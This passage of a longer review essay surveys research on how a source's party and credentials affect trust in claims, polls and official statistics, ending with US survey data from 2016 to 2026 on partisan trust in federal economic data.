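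Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, describes one experiment in which participants read that either some Democratic governors or some Republican governors had questioned the accuracy of the models. The Democratic version reduced support for science, while the Republican version had little negative effect. Kriner attributes the difference to people already expecting Republicans to be critical. The claim was verbal but concerned numerical projections, so this is one of the closer parallels to a dispute over official figures.

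The researchers then used real quotations. Support for using the models fell by 13 percent among people who read a statement by Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, that played down their value. A statement by John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, had little effect. This comparison is less strict than the one with the unnamed governors because each man used his own words. Cuomo was also governing a state with a severe outbreak, so people might have given his opinion extra weight regardless of his party.

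Surprise does not explain all of the results. Democrats became more supportive of science and of the models after reading that Republican governors doubted them. Predictable criticism should have left their views about the same, so this looks more like a reaction against the other side. Republicans' support for the science had little effect, although on Kriner's account it should have been the more surprising message.

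Other researchers have found only small benefits from choosing an unlikely source. In a second experiment, run in July 2016 with 960 people, Swire and colleagues attributed explanations of Trump's true and false statements to Democrats, Republicans or a nonpartisan fact-checking website. Republican corrections reduced belief in the false statements only very slightly more than the others did, and mainly among Republicans who did not support Trump. Support for Trump predicted people's beliefs afterward much better than the source of the correction did.

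One of the researchers, Adam Berinsky, had earlier found that Republicans were especially effective at correcting rumors about Obama's health care law. Swire and colleagues suggest that the statements they tested may not have been as closely tied to Republican positions. If a Republican can correct a statement without conceding anything, the correction is no more informative than one from anyone else.

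In *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021), Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues tested corrections about the dangers of COVID-19, the dangers of climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus were never more effective than standard ones, and adding a party to the message also did little. Benegal and Scruggs had found Republicans persuasive on climate change, so an unexpected endorsement does not reliably change minds even on the same subject.

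Politicians are hard to recruit to vouch for statistics that help the other side. Doing so might cost them a primary, and their supporters may decide that they no longer belong to the group. A president's opponents could probably do more than anyone else to reassure their own voters about a jobs report, but they would be giving up a line of attack.

### Feeling at one with the source

For conservatives, a Republican who accepts climate science is both a surprising source and one of their own. Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, focus on the shared identity. They argue that people resist an unwelcome message from the other side because it feels like an attack on who they are, and that the same message is less threatening from someone who shares their identity. Resistance should therefore depend on how strongly people feel that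 they and the source belong together, which the researchers call oneness.

In the first of two studies, 651 Americans said how likely they were to urge friends and family to support a federal tax on meat. About two weeks later, they read a message proposing a 10 percent tax to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone read the same text, but it came from an organization with conservative, liberal or bipartisan values. Participants then answered the tax question again. The researchers measured participants' oneness with the source by asking how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the source, and by having them choose among seven pairs of circles that represented closeness.

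The first study used a policy argument in words and measured people's intention to persuade others. The second measured attitudes. Both supported the idea that oneness helps explain why people respond better to a source that shares their politics. The researchers also predicted a stronger effect among people whose politics mattered more to their sense of self, but they did not consistently find one. That is a problem for an explanation based on identity, since people with more of their identity at stake should have more to protect.

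The evidence on oneness is also partly correlational, because the researchers could randomly assign a source but not a feeling of closeness to it. In the first study, people who felt more oneness with the organization had become more willing to promote the tax (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But oneness was more strongly related to how willing they had been two weeks earlier (0.48), before they had heard of the organization. Some participants probably felt close to the group because it proposed something they already liked. A similar problem would arise with a statistics agency, since people may feel it is on their side because its latest figures suit them.

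A political label does not guarantee closeness either. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a conservative source did not make Republicans feel much oneness with it, so the researchers made the label more explicit in the new experiments. Even so, average oneness in the first of these was only 2.5 on a seven-point scale. That experiment also gave little sign that closeness to the source spreads to other opinions, since oneness was almost unrelated to changes in people's willingness to promote tax credits for solar power or a ban on high-capacity gun magazines.

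A conservative group would not normally propose a tax on meat, so its endorsement might also persuade conservatives because it is unexpected. Liberals' reactions could help separate the two explanations. If shared identity matters most, liberals should respond better to the liberal group, but if surprise matters most, they too should respond better to the conservative one.

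## Whether credentials change the effect

A voter who does not feel close to a statistics agency may still believe its figures, because trained statisticians compile them or because the law keeps politicians from altering them. A source's credentials are the signs that it is competent or independent, such as degrees, posts, survey methods and legal safeguards. An agency has more control over these than over the cues in party-cue experiments. It can publish its methods and explain how it appoints its staff, but it cannot choose the president or make the opposition praise its figures.

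Credentials might raise trust equally on both sides. They might raise it most among people who would otherwise distrust the source, which would narrow the partisan gap. Or people might respect a source's expertise only when they like its conclusion.

To find out, a researcher can cross party with credential. Imagine a jobs report that reflects well on a Republican president. Half the readers in each party see the report alone, and the other half also learn that career statisticians produced it. These invented figures give the percentage who would trust the report under each possibility:

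| Possibility | Republicans, report alone | Republicans, with credential | Democrats, report alone | Democrats, with credential | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps both sides equally | 70 | 80 | 40 | 50 | Stays at 30 |
| Narrows the gap | 70 | 75 | 40 | 55 | Falls to 20 |
| Counts only when the result is welcome | 70 | 90 | 40 | 40 | Rises to 50 |

The credential raises average trust by 10 points in every row. A researcher who reported only this main effect could not tell the three possibilities apart, because they differ in the interaction, which is how much more the credential raises trust among one party's members than among the other's.

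Even a wider gap would not prove that people judged the credential by the conclusion, since Republicans might respect statisticians more than Democrats do. The researcher would also have to show some readers a report that reflects badly on the president. If the same credential then helped among Democrats but not among Republicans, a party difference in respect for statisticians could not explain both results.

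### Scientists with the same degrees

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman kept the credentials the same and changed the conclusion. They introduced about 1,500 American adults to three invented scientists who wrote about climate change, nuclear waste and concealed handguns. Each scientist had a doctorate and a professorship from leading universities and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. For each scientist, participants read one of two randomly assigned book excerpts, which either warned of a serious risk or played it down. They then said whether a friend who wanted to learn about the subject should regard the scientist as a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

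The researchers grouped people using the cultural scales from their earlier risk survey, with solidarists renamed "communitarians." They estimated that when the climate scientist warned of high risk, egalitarian communitarians were over 70 percentage points more likely than hierarchical individualists to call him an expert. When the same scientist said the evidence was too weak to support a conclusion, hierarchical individualists were over 50 points more likely to call him an expert. The gaps were about as large for handguns and smaller for nuclear waste.

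The best evidence that people judge credentials by the conclusion is that the two groups swapped views on whether someone was an expert when his conclusion changed, even though his degrees stayed the same. People who reason this way will also tend to think that most experts agree with them, since they don't count the others as experts. That could explain why Americans disagree about what scientists believe as well as about the facts. This doesn't mean that telling people about a scientific consensus must divide them further, and critics of the theory say that experiments with such messages have mostly not found this effect.

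Every scientist in the study had excellent credentials, so it did not test how people would have rated an author with none. A professorship might have raised everyone's opinion of the climate scientist and still left an enormous gap. Prior beliefs could account for part of the gap, as in the example of the crime bureau. Someone who has often heard that nearly all climate scientists agree has some reason to doubt the expertise of one who does not. That explanation works less well for concealed handguns, because few people know what most criminologists think about them.

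### Doctors, economists and universities

An experiment about masks in the COVID-19 pandemic did include a source without credentials. 206 Democrats and Republicans, aged about 21 on average, read a statement calling for a national mask mandate. They were told that its author was either a doctor or a layperson, with ties to either the Democratic or the Republican Party.

Participants trusted the author more when the author was a doctor. Republicans also trusted an author from their own party more and thought that author more competent, while Democrats did not. Yet neither the author's profession nor the author's party affected how people received the statement. Democrats supported the mandate more than Republicans did and argued with the statement less, whoever had written it. Excluding the 37 people who misremembered the author's party gave similar results.

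People can therefore trust a source without accepting its claim. A Republican could think the doctor well qualified and still oppose the mandate, perhaps because medical training doesn't settle whether the government should impose one. The statement always favored the mandate, so the experiment could not test whether Republicans would have thought more highly of a doctor who opposed it.

Expert labels did somewhat better with factual claims. *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo Reyes Cordova, a doctoral researcher at Sciences Po. He asked 1,054 American adults to rate the accuracy of four claims, about climate change, taxes, genetically modified food, and immigration and crime. Some saw the claims with no source, and others saw them attributed to "a scientist" or to a specialist such as an economist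 or a sociologist.

Attributing the four claims to an expert modestly raised their perceived accuracy overall, but the effect came mainly from two of them. One was that taxing the rich and corporations reduces government revenue. Conservatives rated this claim as more accurate than liberals did, but naming an expert raised belief in both groups, as the first row of the table above shows. The other was that humans are changing the climate. Naming an expert raised belief in this claim among conservatives but not liberals, which narrowed the gap between them. Liberals may already have rated the claim too highly for an expert to add much.

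Conservatives reported more trust in economists and agricultural scientists than in sociologists and environmental scientists, although they trusted all of them less than liberals did. But when they judged a particular claim, the expert's field made no consistent difference. The sample was balanced by ideology but not nationally representative, and the experiment presented each claim in only one direction, so it could not repeat the test in the 2011 study.

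A university's name is harder to use as a credential, because Republicans and Democrats value it so differently. In surveys from 2013 and 2014 reported by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, 55 to 59 percent of Republicans thought claims from universities were likely to be wrong, compared with 8 to 10 percent of Democrats.

*How political leanings can skew perceptions of academic findings* (Dolan, 2023) describes two experiments in which Lauren Ratliff Santoro and Emily Sydnor varied what they told people about the university behind a research finding. In October 2018, 835 people read that research had found climate change to be mainly human or mainly natural. The research was attributed to the University of California at Berkeley, which Americans tend to see as liberal, to Texas A&M, which they tend to see as conservative, or to no university. In September 2021, another 1,233 people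 read that research had found the racial wealth gap to be the result of either discrimination or individual choices. The university was fictional, and the researchers described it as liberal to some participants and conservative to others.

Liberals gave research more credit when it came from the liberal university and less when it came from the conservative one. The university hardly affected conservatives, who in the second experiment doubted research that contradicted their views wherever it came from. Berkeley and Texas A&M are both large research universities, so liberals were probably responding more to a school's politics than to its competence. Sydnor also said that liberals were more willing to believe research that contradicted typical liberal positions if a liberal university had produced it. Similarly, a Republican can persuade other Republicans about climate change.

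Sydnor cautions that both samples contained fewer conservatives than liberals, and perhaps too few to detect an effect. The results therefore don't show that conservatives care less about where research comes from.

### A news outlet with no reputation

People associate Berkeley, like any real institution, with many things besides competence. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news website called 24hr Nation. In October 2020 they showed its logo to 2,497 Americans. Some read that its editors had won an award for independent journalism, some read that its owners had won an "Ignoble Press Award," and the rest learned nothing more about it. About a week later, the first group read that the outlet met all nine of an invented rating service's standards for credibility and transparency, the second read that it severely violated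 them, and the third again learned nothing more.

These credentials affected trust. The bad reports lowered trust in 24hr Nation by 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and the good ones raised it and made the outlet seem less biased. The effects were half as strong in the last round of the survey, on average about six days after the second report. People who read the good reports also thought slightly less of *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. The researchers wonder whether people have a limited amount of trust to distribute among news sources, but they call the evidence suggestive.

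Trust in the outlet did much less to make its arguments persuasive. Participants read a 24hr Nation editorial supporting short-time work, a policy under which companies cut hours in a crisis and the state makes up part of the lost wages. Few Americans had heard of the policy, so partisanship should not have interfered much with persuasion. But the outlet's credentials had no measurable effect on whether the editorial persuaded participants, either immediately or at the next survey.

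The results were mixed on more partisan topics. In the final round, some people read editorials for gun rights and for tariffs, others read editorials against both, and the rest read about nonpolitical subjects. The editorial for tariffs seemed to backfire among people who knew nothing about 24hr Nation, leaving them 0.18 points less favorable to tariffs on a five-point scale, but it made those who had read good reports of the outlet 0.38 points more favorable. The gun-rights editorial showed a similar pattern, but the evidence for it weakened when the researchers adjusted for participants' other characteristics (the P-value rose from 0.02 to 0.15).

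Even the tariff result calls for caution, because the editorial also did better among people who had read unfavorable reports about the outlet than among people who had read nothing. A credential can't explain that difference. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess suggest that favorable and unfavorable reports may both have made the outlet more familiar.

The researchers found few large differences between political groups. Some results suggested that good reports raised the outlet's standing more among Republicans and conservatives, and that bad reports lowered it more among Democrats and liberals. If that holds up, a new source might gain from showing its credentials to the people usually most suspicious of the media. An established agency would be in a different position because people already have opinions about it.

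### Whether a better method makes a poll more believable

Opinion polls are closer to official statistics than editorials are. The American unemployment rate, for example, comes from a survey. Anyone can judge a survey by asking how the researchers chose the sample, how many people answered and who paid for it. Pollsters treat these details as the main test of quality, but ordinary readers also pay close attention to the result.

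In *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, Madson and Hillygus (2019) kept the pollster and method the same and changed only the finding. In April 2017 they showed 600 people on Mechanical Turk a poll about making immigrants from Muslim countries register with the government. The poll was attributed to Gallup, one of the best-known American polling firms, and included a note on method beneath the graph. In one version the public favored registration by 61 percent to 34, in another it was opposed by the same margin, and in a third it was almost evenly split.

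People whose side had the majority in the poll rated it two to three steps higher than their opponents did, on a thirteen-step scale that combined accuracy, trustworthiness and informativeness. When the poll showed an even split, the ratings of supporters and opponents of registration did not differ significantly. People judged the poll by its result even though it carried Gallup's name and a note on method. No version lacked these credentials, so we can't tell whether they reduced the effect at all.

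A second experiment, with a national sample in October 2016, gave similar results for the presidential race. Clinton's supporters rated a poll about three steps higher than Trump's supporters did when it put her 9 points ahead, but not when it put her 1 point ahead. The researchers didn't show anyone a poll with a large Trump lead because they thought it would look unbelievable at the time.

Madson and Hillygus believe their design separates motivated reasoning from ordinary updating, because people with the same opinion judged the same kind of poll differently depending on its result. But Tappin and colleagues' objection to outcome-switching experiments applies here too. People tend to know others who share their views, so a supporter of registration, or a Trump voter in a town full of Trump voters, may sincerely expect a majority to agree with them and be surprised by a poll in which most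 people don't.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys* (Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Israel's 1996 election in which left-leaning voters were more likely than right-leaning voters to trust polls that predicted a victory for the Labor candidate, Shimon Peres.

In *Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion Polls* (2017), Kuru, Pasek and Traugott tested whether information about a poll's method weakens this tendency. They gave 1,211 American adults reports of polls on gun control and abortion, and randomly varied which side had the majority, whether Fox News or MSNBC reported it, and whether the report gave much detail about the method or none. People found polls less credible when the majority disagreed with them, especially if they knew a lot about politics. The network made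 no difference. The researchers cautiously reported some evidence that details of the method could reduce the bias.

*When polls disagree* (2020) reports a follow-up experiment, run before the 2016 presidential election, in which people saw polls that could differ in quality as well as in result. People again found polls more credible when their own candidate was leading, but this bias was weaker when one poll was visibly better than another. More educated people were better at identifying the high-quality poll, but unexpectedly, it was among less educated people that differences in quality reduced the bias.

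These two results are compatible. Someone can give a poll credit for a good sample and still rate it higher when it favors their candidate. Someone who cannot easily rank the polls by method might still take the visible difference between them as a sign that there is more to judge than who is ahead. The researchers did not test that explanation, but whatever the reason, recognizing quality and being less biased are separate abilities. The results of Traugott's experiment are slightly more hopeful than his statement in the University of Michigan's *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates* that people judge polls by whether the results confirm what they already think and not by their quality.

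Holbrook and colleagues analyzed three telephone experiments conducted in Ohio between 1997 and 2000 with a total of about 2,100 people. Interviewers described an imaginary poll on school funding, handguns or the state lottery. In the handgun version, either 65 or 35 percent of Ohioans favored a ban on sales. The poll had a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people and a response rate of 30 or 70 percent. A newspaper or the National Rifle Association had paid for it, and either Gallup or a market research firm had carried it out.

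Respondents then said whether the poll was accurate and whether policymakers should consider it. Education and agreement with the result both seemed to matter, but most clearly in combination with other factors. People gave a poll more credit for rigor only when they could understand the method (roughly measured by education) and were motivated to think about it. Most people who hear a statistic on the news probably don't meet both conditions.

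According to Holbrook and colleagues, people in experiments in Germany, Hungary and the United States trusted surveys more if they heard that the sample was large or representative, and educated people responded more to such details. But in a national American sample, listing several features of a survey's method reduced trust in its findings, perhaps because the list drew attention to the survey's limitations. A full account of response rates and margins of error gives a reader who dislikes the result something to object to. Statistical agencies publish such accounts because specialists need them, but the accounts may not reassure other readers.

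Su and McLeod (2022), in *Opinion Polls in Context*, tested whether naming the pollster helps a poll's credibility when a politician quotes it. In their first experiment, 141 students read that more than half of Americans supported expanding the wall on the Mexican border. The claim appeared either as a plain statement or in a tweet by Trump, and was attributed to either Gallup or "a recent poll." The tweet made the poll seem less credible overall and made people's ratings depend more on their party, but mainly when it did not name Gallup.

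The second experiment, with 459 Democrats and Republicans on Mechanical Turk, used polls about Obama's health care law. A politician's tweet again made people more strongly favor the polls they liked, and naming a pollster again reduced this. When Su and McLeod looked at the parties separately, however, naming a pollster made a detectable difference only among Republicans. It did not raise the credibility of polls in general within either party.

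Trump always quoted the poll that found a majority against the law, and Biden always quoted the one that found a majority for it. This is realistic, but it means the experiment can't separate dislike of a poll's result from dislike of the man who quoted it. The experiment also divided 459 people among eight versions, which leaves fewer than 60 for each, even before they are split by party. The finding makes sense, since a reader who suspects Trump of choosing a convenient poll may be reassured to learn that Gallup ran it, but it needs a larger test.

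### What people learned about the Federal Reserve

Laws can protect an institution from politicians in a way that a degree or a good sample can't. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates without the president's approval. The president nominates the members of its governing board and the Senate confirms them, but their terms last 14 years, so they can stay after that president leaves office.

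Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025), in *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, tested whether telling people about such safeguards makes them trust the Fed. On January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, they surveyed 5,532 Americans through Prolific. A quarter read about the Fed's structure, including the 14-year terms and the mix of Republicans and Democrats on the committee that sets interest rates. Another quarter read about its aims of high employment and stable prices, which the text described as nonpartisan. A third group read about its record of raising interest rates while inflation fell from 9 percent to about 3. The rest read none of these.

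Before reading anything, 57 percent of people saw the Fed as politically neutral, 31 percent thought it favored the party they opposed, and 12 percent thought it favored their own. Those who thought it favored the opposing party trusted it much less than those who thought it neutral. They also rated it less independent on all five questions, which covered its legal protection, its freedom to set policy, its appointments, its budget and its willingness to resist inflation.

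About 70 percent of participants answered again a week later. The delay made it less likely that they were just repeating what the researchers seemed to want. Converted into percentages from the researchers' statistical model, the results were:

| A week later | No message | Structure | Aims | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the Fed as politically neutral | 54% | 60% | 59% | 57% |
| Had more trust than before that it would manage inflation and unemployment | 28% | 30% | 29% | 27% |
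| Had more trust than before that it cared about all Americans | 42% | 47% | 47% | 43% |
| Rated it more independent than before | 48% | 50% | 54% | 48% |

The messages about structure and aims made 5 or 6 percent more of the public see the Fed as neutral, and had a similar effect on trust in its concern for ordinary people. None of the messages clearly affected trust in its competence, including the one about its record, which was the only one to offer evidence of competence. People's answers also changed a good deal without any message. In the group that read none, 42 percent trusted the Fed's concern more than they had a week earlier.

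The message about structure explained that long terms help protect the board from political pressure, but it had no clear effect on how independent people thought the Fed was. Oddly, the message about aims did have a clear effect, although it didn't mention legal safeguards. People may have taken "independent" to mean fair to both parties. If so, an institution might gain more from explaining whom it serves than from explaining its legal status.

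Some people may not want the Fed to be independent. Republicans who thought the Fed favored their party were less likely than those who thought it neutral to agree that it set policy without officials' approval or controlled its own budget. Kuang and colleagues suggest that these Republicans may have accepted or even welcomed a Fed closer to the new administration. If so, telling them that the president cannot control the Fed would not give them a reason to trust it.

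The messages also affected how people used information from the Fed. On the first day, after reading one message or none, everyone read the same short article based on the Fed's latest statement, then revised their economic forecasts. When forecasting interest rates, people who had seen no message gave their own earlier forecast a weight of about 42 percent, while those who had seen one gave it 35 to 37 percent and so relied slightly more on the article. The message about the Fed's record had the largest effect, and it also most increased how reliable people found the article. Inflation forecasts for the next year showed no such difference, but those for five years ahead did.

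Kuang and colleagues' results support the claim that good communication makes a few more people see the Fed as neutral. The researchers conclude more broadly that it can reduce biased perceptions of the Fed, but they pooled everyone in these tests and did not report whether the messages helped more among people who had thought the Fed sided with the other party.

### How much each credential helped

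The experiments measured different outcomes, and a credential that improved one often left another unchanged:

| Credential | Opinion of the source or poll | Acceptance of the claim | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical profession | Higher trust | No effect found | No narrowing in how people received the message |
| Expert label | Not compared with and without the label | Slightly higher | Narrower on climate change |
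| University name | Liberals favored a liberal university | Mixed | No sign of narrowing |
| Award and quality rating for a new outlet | Clearly higher, half as strong after about six days | Mixed | Some signs of a difference by party |
| Visible quality of a poll's method | Higher among educated people, sometimes lower overall | Not the main outcome | Weaker bias, especially among the less educated |
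| Pollster's name | Mixed | Not compared with and without the name | Weaker bias when a politician quotes the poll |
| Federal Reserve's structure and aims | Slightly higher on some measures | Slightly more reliance on its news | Not reported |

Credentials had their largest effect on trust in an unfamiliar, invented outlet and a much smaller effect on trust in the Federal Reserve. The experiments with the mask statement and the invented outlet measured both trust in the source and acceptance of its claims, and in both experiments credentials increased trust more than acceptance. None of these experiments found that a credential removed people's preference for welcome conclusions, and the 2011 study suggests that on a subject like climate change, whether people give weight to a credential can depend on the conclusion it supports.

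The evidence that credentials narrow the gap is even weaker, partly because an interaction is much harder to measure than an average effect. When a study divides people evenly between two parties and two versions, the interaction's margin of error is twice that of the average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people.

If about half the participants trust the source, a study with 206 people, like the mask experiment, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the parties only if the credential raised trust by about 39 percentage points more in one party than in the other. With 459 people, as in Su and McLeod's second experiment, the difference would have to be about 26 points. Even in the Federal Reserve follow-up, it would have to be about 12 points when comparing one message with no message, and none of the messages raised any of the four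 measures by more than about 6 points overall.

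## Trust in official figures and the party in power

The experiments with credentials followed people for a few weeks at most. Pollsters have been asking Americans for much longer, under presidents of both parties, whether they trust economic data from the federal government. The answers have often reversed when the presidency changed parties, but they also depend heavily on the question's wording.

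### Economic data from Obama to Trump

In October 2016, a month before the election to succeed President Obama, the business news program Marketplace and the polling firm Edison Research asked Americans how much they trusted the federal government's economic data. *Marketplace and Edison Research Reveal a Dramatic Shift* (twebster, 2018) reported that 86 percent of Hillary Clinton's supporters trusted the data, compared with 31 percent of Trump's.

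Two years later, with Trump in office, trust had risen from 38 to 73 percent among Republicans and fallen from 78 to 51 percent among Democrats. Trust among the public as a whole rose only from 55 to 60 percent because the two changes nearly canceled out.

Marketplace's *How much do you trust government data?* extends the comparison to the fall of 2020. Among supporters of the Democratic candidate, distrust rose from 13 percent in 2016 to 46 percent in 2020. Among Trump's supporters, it fell from "almost half" to 16 percent. The actual drop was probably larger, because "almost half" seems to refer to the 48 percent who did not trust the data at all in 2016, while the 16 percent includes people who only somewhat distrusted it. Since 31 percent of Trump's supporters trusted the data in 2016, up to 69 percent could have distrusted it.

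Some people distrust official figures for reasons unrelated to party. One Trump supporter in rural Kentucky told Marketplace that he did not believe the figures because his community had few jobs and had not seen the growth they described. Trump campaigned in places like this in 2016, so local experience may explain some of his supporters' doubts. But local economies are unlikely to have improved enough over the next two years to explain why trust among Republicans nearly doubled.

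The reversal may have taken a while. In January 2018, a year after Trump took office, YouGov found that a majority in each party had at least some trust in the government's economic data and about a third in each did not. That October, Edison found a 22-point gap between the parties. The two firms use different samples, which may explain some of the difference. But YouGov also reports that in the last three years of Trump's first term, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think the government undercounted the unemployed, and it does not mention the first year.

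### The fall among Democrats in 2025

YouGov asks almost the same question as Edison, about "the data reported about the economy by the federal government." In YouGov's *Trust in Government Statistics* (2025), a survey from early March 2025, Democrats and Republicans trusted the data equally, about seven weeks after Trump returned to office. A year later, YouGov found a gap of 45 points. The Economist/YouGov (2025) polled people on the same question in between:

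| Poll | President | Republicans who trusted the data | Democrats who trusted the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, October 2016 | Obama | 38% | 78% |
| Edison, October 2018 | Trump | 73% | 51% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | Trump | 55% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, September 2025 | Trump | 54% | 29% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Trump | 67% | 22% |

If Democrats distrusted the data simply because a Republican was president, their trust should already have been low in March 2025. Opinions of the economy changed much faster than trust in the data. YouGov (2025) reports that the parties' views on whether the economy was getting worse flipped after the November 2024 election, before Trump took office.

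People may still have associated the data with Joe Biden in March, since most of the figures they had heard by then described his presidency. In the same survey, Democrats rated particular statistics as though he were still in office. About 51 percent of them called the unemployment rate trustworthy, compared with 33 percent of Republicans, and the results for inflation were nearly identical. By early 2026 the parties had switched, with the share who called the inflation rate untrustworthy rising from 23 to 40 percent among Democrats and falling from 33 to 25 percent among Republicans.

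Democrats may also have reacted to what the administration did after March. Thousands of federal employees left or lost their jobs, and in August Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Trust among the public as a whole fell from 53 percent in March to 42 percent in YouGov's poll of August 1–4, within days of the dismissal, and was 41 percent a week later (YouGov, 2025). YouGov had not asked the question between March and August, so the polls cannot show how much the dismissal mattered, and much of the fall could have come before August.

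Independents are a useful comparison because they belong to neither the party in power nor the opposition. Their trust fell 18 points between March and September, from 48 to 30 percent, while Democrats' trust fell 25 points. Many independents lean toward the Democrats, but in September trust was even lower, at 25 percent, among those who leaned toward neither party. Although more people were also answering "don't know" by then, most of the fall among Democrats seems to have had causes that also affected people outside the party.

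The size of the fall is uncertain too. The March figure for Democrats comes from 380 people and has a margin of error of about 7 points. A larger poll two weeks earlier, YouGov's *How much do you trust the data reported about the economy* (2025), appears to put trust among the whole public at 44 percent, compared with 53 percent in the March poll. The March sample may therefore have been unusually trusting, but ordinary sampling error could not explain the fall from 54 percent to 22 among Democrats.

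People who distrust the figures usually think the figures are wrong in a particular direction. In early 2026, 62 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans told YouGov that the government underestimates unemployment. Democrats were also about twice as likely as Republicans to think it underestimates inflation. Both errors would make the president's economic record look better. During Biden's presidency, more Republicans than Democrats thought that the government underestimated unemployment.

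The number of COVID-19 deaths is different because the parties have held opposite views of it for years. In 2026, even with a Republican president, 38 percent of Republicans still thought the government overestimated it, compared with 13 percent of Democrats. Republicans seem to have changed their opinion of a figure that reflects on whoever is in office, but kept their opinion of one their party had already taken a position on.

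### Why another poll found almost no gap

SSRS (2026), another American polling firm, found almost no partisan gap in March 2026, about three weeks after YouGov found one of 45 points. Among the 1,030 adults it surveyed, 53 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats tended to trust "federal statistics," compared with 39 percent of independents.

The polls asked about different statistics and attributed them to different sources. YouGov asked about economic data from "the federal government," which may lead people to think of the president. The questionnaire in SSRS's *The Public's Views on the Value of Federal Statistics* (2026) attributed the statistics to agencies and gave three examples: the unemployment rate, the population count and obesity statistics. Only the unemployment rate is about the economy, and obesity statistics do not obviously reflect on a president.

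The polls also offered different answer choices. YouGov let people say they trusted or distrusted the data completely or somewhat, or that they didn't know. SSRS offered only "tend to trust" and "tend not to trust," so people with no firm opinion had to lean one way. But only about 8 percent of YouGov's respondents expressed neither trust nor distrust, so forcing them to choose would probably not eliminate a 28-point difference among Democrats.

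SSRS had also just asked the same people how much confidence they had in the federal government, the media and social media influencers. Democrats who had just criticized the government might have felt freer to judge its statistics separately. About 69 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the federal government, compared with 32 percent of Republicans. If half of Democrats trusted federal statistics, at least 19 percent of Democrats must have done so despite having little or no confidence in the government.

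The firms also recruit respondents differently. YouGov uses a panel of people who volunteered for surveys and weights their answers to match the population. SSRS recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses. Volunteers might be more interested in politics, and so more partisan, than people who joined because a pollster wrote to them.

A third series helps to separate wording from sampling. The American Statistical Association, a professional body, has been tracking trust in federal statistics with NORC, using AmeriSpeak, the random panel from Stagnaro and colleagues' table experiment. American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025) gives results by party for three months of 2025. In September, Democrats and Republicans gave opposite answers to the two questions:

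| Poll | What people judged | Sample | Republicans who trusted it | Democrats who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, September 2025 | Economic data from the federal government | Volunteers | 54% | 29% |
| American Statistical Association, September 2025 | Federal statistics | Random panel | 46% | 63% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Economic data from the federal government | Volunteers | 67% | 22% |
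| SSRS, March 2026 | Federal statistics | Random panel | 53% | 50% |

The association counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it, but this does not explain the contrast. When The Economist/YouGov sorted people the same way, trust was 28 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans, almost the same as before.

In this table the wording and the type of sample always change together, so either could explain the difference in results. However, in another poll on the AmeriSpeak panel about information from federal agencies, Democrats were the less trusting party, as they are in YouGov's polls. Random samples can therefore produce that pattern when the question is about the government. Wording is probably the main reason for the difference, but a pollster would have to assign the two questions at random within one sample to be sure.

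Wording may matter so much because many people have no settled view of the agencies. In the association's surveys, 42 percent of adults said they were not familiar with federal statistical agencies, and 47 percent neither agreed nor disagreed that the agencies' statistics are generally accurate. People without an opinion have to base their answer on what the question brings to mind. In February 2026, 30 percent of respondents in YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) called the Bureau of Labor Statistics trustworthy, 21 percent called it untrustworthy, and the rest had no view either way. A week or two later, 52 percent of another YouGov sample said they distrusted the government's economic data, much of which comes from the Bureau.

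Democrats' trust also fell on the question about federal statistics, though by less than on YouGov's question. The share of Democrats who tended to trust the statistics fell from 57 percent in June 2025 (SSRS, 2025) to 50 percent the following March. The share who thought the people at statistical agencies were honest and professional fell further, from 53 to 41 percent. Among Republicans it stayed at 34 percent, still lower than among Democrats.

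Trust in federal statistics has been fairly steady since June 2025, when 55 percent of adults tended to trust them. The newest estimate, from the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*, is 51 percent in September 2026, a difference small enough to be chance. The true level may be lower, because people who distrust official surveys may be less willing to answer any survey, and the association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026) gives response rates of about 2 to 3 percent for 2025.

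### Information from the government

The other AmeriSpeak poll came from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 1,036 adults said how much they trusted what federal agencies tell them about the government. The center had asked the same question in 2020 and 2024. These are the shares who trusted the agencies at least a moderate amount:

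| | September 2020 (Trump) | Summer 2024 (Biden) | Summer 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

In its list of key findings, AP-NORC describes the party figures as the shares of people with "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but they also include people with moderate trust. Only 9 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats had more than moderate trust in 2026.

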